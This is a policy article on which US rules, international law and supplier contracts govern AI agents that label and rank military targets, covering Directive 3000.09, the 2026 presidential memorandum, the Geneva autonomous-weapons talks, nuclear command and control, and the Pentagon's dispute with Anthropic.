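Suppose a team of AI agents notices a truck near a bridge in an opponent's territory. The agents send an unarmed drone for a closer look, label the truck a missile launcher and rank three ways to strike it. An officer checks the label, a commander approves the top-ranked option, and an aircraft fires a guided missile.

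| Step | Main rule | Where the rule stops |
|---|---|---|
| Agents redirect the drone | Privacy and intelligence law, if the drone collects information about Americans | The Pentagon's weapons directive excludes unarmed platforms |
| Agents label the truck and rank the options | The president's June 2026 memorandum on AI and the Pentagon's responsible-AI tenets | Neither sets a maximum error rate |
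| Officer and commander approve the strike | Law of armed conflict | It requires "feasible" checks, which depend on the circumstances |
| Missile homes in on the truck | Directive 3000.09 | It requires "appropriate" human judgment without defining the term |
| Staff assess the strike | Pentagon policy on reporting possible violations of the law of war | Someone has to notice the mistake |

US and allied cyber agencies also issued guidance on AI agents in April 2026, but it is security advice and does not govern decisions to attack.

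### Whether Directive 3000.09 covers recommendations

Directive 3000.09 is the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. Its latest public version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023), defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon system attacks only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

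Experts disagree about whether the directive also covers software that only recommends. Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that it does not, while Annett and Giordano write that it requires human involvement in all operational engagements of AI-based systems. The text fits the first reading much better, because it expressly excludes autonomous systems that are not weapon systems. It also excludes unarmed platforms and cyber capabilities.

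The directive's glossary does, however, count a weapon system as semi-autonomous if it uses autonomy to identify possible targets, point them out to an operator or prioritise the selected ones, as long as the operator decides what to attack. A ranking program in a missile battery's fire-control computer would therefore be covered as part of a weapon system, but the same program on an intelligence officer's screen at headquarters would probably fall outside the directive.

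The directive relies on the Pentagon dictionary's definition of "weapon system", which includes the related equipment and personnel that a weapon needs to be self-sufficient. A lawyer could argue that AI agents supplying an aircraft with targets are related equipment. The argument is weak for a project like Agent Network, because the aircraft could fire the same missile at coordinates from a human analyst.

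Annett and Giordano's reading is too broad even for weapons. The directive requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person to approve each shot. The Pentagon may field an autonomous weapon if three senior officials approve it before formal development and three approve it again before fielding. The deputy secretary can waive this review if there is an urgent military need. Some systems need no such review, such as a ship's automatic defences against incoming missiles, if an operator supervises and can stop them.

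The word "appropriate" has no formal definition. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* notes that in 2016 US diplomats called the standard deliberately vague, because the right level of judgment depends on the weapon and the setting.

If the rules covered the agents as part of a semi-autonomous weapon system, the agents would not need the senior review. Their developers would still have to test them under realistic conditions against an opponent that adapts, and look for unexpected behaviour. Their data sources would have to be open to audit, and lawyers would have to review the system. An officer could then expect to find out whether the label "launcher" came from a photograph or from another agent's summary.

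The directive also affects which targeting decisions a commander can leave to the weapon. A commander who approves a strike on a particular truck by a bridge has selected an individual target. "Any launcher in the valley" is a general class, which the directive does not count as a specific target group. A drone that chose its own target from that class would be an autonomous weapon and would normally need the senior review. Just Security describes a harder case, in which a commander sends a swarm of drones against a particular tank formation and the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. It is uncertain whether the drones may then hunt for the individual tanks.

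### A revision due in September

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on June 5, 2026, President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days, until September 3, to update the directive and ordered it reviewed annually after that. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version, so the public still has only the 2023 text.

Several proposals would bring decision-support systems into the directive. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the directive to include oversight rules for them. An article in Just Security recommends that the Pentagon clarify where agents that propose courses of action belong. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the software kill chain itself as a weapon system. That would close the gap, but it would need careful drafting, because the Maven Smart System also handles logistics and budget data, and few people would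 want a weapons review for those functions.

Trump's memorandum already applies to decision support, because it covers all AI that the national security agencies adopt. It requires the agencies to ensure that their systems are reliable and controllable, and it holds commanders responsible for lawful use. It gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI. But these are instructions within the executive branch, and the memorandum gives nobody outside it a right to enforce them in court. EPIC, a privacy group, complains in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum gives only "lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy.

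In April 2026 the Pentagon also approved a revision of its guidance on choosing targets but did not publish it, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. The revised doctrine says that in current systems a human initiates actions. A new chapter on the future envisions systems "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and says the speed of war may require complete autonomy. It also warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but does not provide them.

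A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions". Ordering the missile strike in the example would surely count as critical. It is less clear whether labelling the truck would, although the label largely determines whether anyone considers a strike.

### What Congress has required

LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, counts nearly two dozen AI provisions in the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2026. One requires the Pentagon to set up a steering committee of senior officials to make policy on evaluating advanced AI and reducing its risks. Another requires a standard framework for assessing the AI models the Pentagon already uses, with guidelines for buying new ones. Rosen and Anderson-Samways expect a team created under section 1533 to develop the framework.

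The framework could cover software that the weapons directive leaves out, since a language model that labels trucks is an AI model in use whether or not it is part of a weapon. But approving a model would not replace testing the whole team of agents.

The act for fiscal year 2027 was still unfinished in October. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported the Senate committee's action in July. LawAI lists autonomous weapons policy and AI procurement among the subjects of the draft provisions. None of these provisions binds the Pentagon until Congress passes a final text and the president signs it.

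### What the law of armed conflict requires

The law of armed conflict applies no matter how a force finds its target. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) summarises the main duties, which are to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. The fullest treaty text on precautions is Article 57 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but it accepts that its forces must take feasible precautions.

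Article 57 applies to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", so the duties fall on the staff as well as the commander. They must do everything feasible to verify that the truck is a military target. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones. Waiting ten minutes for a radar image is probably feasible if the truck is parked, but it may not be if the crew is raising a missile to fire.

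No treaty sets a minimum probability that a target must reach. In the earlier example, the agent's flags were right about 9 percent of the time on open roads. Such a flag would justify a closer look but fall far short of verification. If the flags were right 90 percent of the time, the decision would be harder, and the commander would have to consider what further checks were possible and who would die if the flag was wrong.

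Even if the truck is a launcher, the commander must not attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Suppose the agents estimate that the missile will kill no civilians, but their summary leaves out an occupied house beside the road. Courts and investigators judge a commander on the information reasonably available at the time. If the drone image on the next screen showed the house, the commander's failure to look would be hard to excuse. The commander's responsibility is less clear if the software never displayed the image. Investigators might then look into the staff who approved the software for this use.

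The duty continues after approval. If a later image shows that the truck is carrying hay bales instead of a missile, those in charge must cancel or suspend the attack. Agents could help by continuing to check the truck while the aircraft is on its way, as long as someone receives their warning and can still call off the strike.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, accepts that decision-support software can help people gather and compare information, but insists that people make the legal judgments. Its position on autonomous weapons is stricter. According to *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026), the ICRC wants a binding treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and restricts the rest.

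A separate rule requires states to review the legality of new weapons and new "means or methods of warfare". Governments disagree on whether this includes software that recommends targets. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to treat decision-support software as a means or method of warfare, which would make the legal review mandatory.

### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The 1980 convention has protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, and the talks could lead to one on autonomous weapons. Its 128 parties held their Seventh Review Conference in Geneva in November 2026.

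They gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. The group will also recommend whether the instrument should be legally binding. Before the conference, the experts had agreed on elements of a possible text, but not on its legal status.

NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026) reports that seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and New Zealand, had proposed starting negotiations on a binding agreement. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, citing the Swiss broadcaster RTS, reports that most countries supported binding rules but the United States and Russia opposed them. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop". The parties decide by consensus, so a few opponents can block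 a proposal that a large majority supports.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and stressed that a binding treaty was still possible. The UN secretary-general had wanted one by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted the missed opportunity, and the Stop Killer Robots coalition called the mandate "watered-down". *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) also describes the outcome as minimal. For now, the law is the same as before the conference.

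A binding protocol might still not cover the agents in the truck example, because a commander orders the strike. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that states have no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons. The experts could therefore, in principle, adopt one that includes targeting software, but this would probably make consensus harder because many armed forces already use such software.

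### Broader texts on military AI

The texts that do cover decision support are political commitments. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on military AI in general, which affirms that international law applies to it. In February 2026 Spain hosted the latest summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), a series that began in the Netherlands in 2023. Only 35 of the 85 countries there endorsed its declaration, and the United States and China did not.

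| Text or process | Support | Binding? | Covers decision support? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law of armed conflict | All states are bound by its customary rules | Yes | Yes, when people use it to plan an attack |
| Geneva talks | Consensus of the convention's parties | No new rules yet | Probably not |
| October 2026 resolution on autonomous weapons | 163 states in the General Assembly's First Committee | No | Probably not |
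| 2024 General Assembly resolution on military AI | Large majority of UN members | No | Yes |
| 2026 REAIM declaration | 35 of 85 countries present | No | Yes |

International law has even fewer specific rules for surveillance that leads to no attack. If the agents only watched the bridge for a month and kept a record of every passing driver, the rules on precautions in attack would not apply. Human rights law protects privacy, but states dispute how far it binds them outside their own territory.

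### Human control of nuclear weapons

The United States, Britain and France have each committed to keeping people in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. In its 2022 nuclear policy review, the United States promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to use them. In November 2024, presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping jointly affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia does not appear to have made a comparable public promise.

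The word "informing" matters most for surveillance. If agents combined satellite and radar data, concluded that an attack was under way and sent that conclusion to the president, a person would still decide whether to retaliate. This arrangement would be consistent with the statement by Biden and Xi, but it would break the US promise of 2022 unless a person also helped prepare the warning. The false alarms of 1979 and 1980 began while warnings were being prepared.

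US rules on this point have become less clear. A framework that accompanied Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI and national security repeated the commitment as a prohibition for federal agencies. Trump's June 2026 memorandum rescinds Biden's "and associated guidance", which seems to include the framework. The new memorandum has a classified annex, which may contain a similar prohibition. In the defence act for fiscal year 2025, Congress also made it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of positive human action in carrying out the president's nuclear decisions, though this provision concerns execution more than warning.

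None of the international statements is a treaty, and inspectors could not easily verify compliance with one. In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command and control, but several nuclear-armed states voted against it.

### Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon

A supplier's terms of sale can also limit how a military uses its software. In February 2026, such limits led to a public dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, whose Claude models Palantir had built into Maven's tools. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic insisted on exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

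Anthropic argued that current models are not reliable enough to choose and attack targets without people. On surveillance, it argued that AI can combine data the government may lawfully buy, such as location records, into a detailed picture of almost anyone's life, and that the law has not caught up with this. Pentagon officials replied that they had no plans for either use and that mass surveillance of Americans was already illegal. Their main objection was that a private company should not decide which lawful operations the military may carry out.

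When Anthropic refused to give way, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Defense Secretary Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, finding that the government had probably punished the company for speaking out. In April a federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation, made under a different law, while it considered the case. Both rulings were interim and did not decide whether the government had acted lawfully.

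The June memorandum strengthens the government's position in future contracts. Agencies must ensure that no company can disable an AI system that the military depends on, or materially change it without the government's approval. They must also, as far as the law allows, end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, with exceptions of up to a year. The first rule makes sense for the military, because a captain under attack can't have a supplier switch off the ship's warning system. But the same rule could prevent a supplier from withdrawing a model after discovering a dangerous fault.

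The memorandum bars "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance", but this doesn't resolve Anthropic's concern about lawfully bought data. The memorandum also doesn't specify whether a supplier may still write limits on use into its contracts.

Neither of Anthropic's exceptions would have stopped Claude from labelling the truck or ranking the strike options, because a commander approved the strike. Contracts are also a limited form of oversight. A supplier may be unable to see what its model does on a classified network, it answers to its owners rather than to voters, and the military can turn to a competitor with looser terms. Still, a company can refuse a use that legislators have not yet considered, and Anthropic's refusal brought the question to public attention.

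### Who does the checking

Most of these rules depend on staff who test systems, review targets and investigate mistakes. The cuts to the Pentagon's operational test office and to Central Command's civilian-harm team, which is down to one person, are concerning. In *The Business of Military AI*, a report for the Brennan Center for Justice, Ayoub (2026) warns that the Pentagon is spending tens of billions of dollars on new technology at "breakneck speed", and that military AI without oversight could endanger civil liberties and lives.

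At the average pace of the Iran campaign, that one person would have had about two minutes for each target in a 12-hour day. Targeting staff and lawyers also review strikes, but two minutes is too short to investigate a building's recent history.

The Joint Staff says one of the key updates in its revised targeting doctrine is a stronger focus on reducing civilian harm. Better guidance helps, but someone still has to apply it to each list of targets.

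The office that helps project teams follow the responsible-AI tenets is also short of staff. It has three people for 378 AI use cases, which would be 126 each. GAO recommended that the Pentagon define the oversight office's responsibilities and meeting schedule more clearly and address the staff shortage. KJZZ reports that the Pentagon agreed with the recommendations, but GAO also found that it was unlikely to fill the vacancies. Most of the ten projects GAO surveyed had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets, and their officials said better access to experts would help.

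The Pentagon is expanding the organisations that will use autonomous systems. On September 30, Hegseth ordered planning for an autonomous warfare command by October 2027, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The Senate committee's version of the 2027 defence act would authorize a similar command with its own budget and authority to run operational tests. Testers inside the command would understand how its units fight and could probably work faster than outsiders. But they would report to the people who wanted the system in service, so the central test office would need enough staff to check their results.
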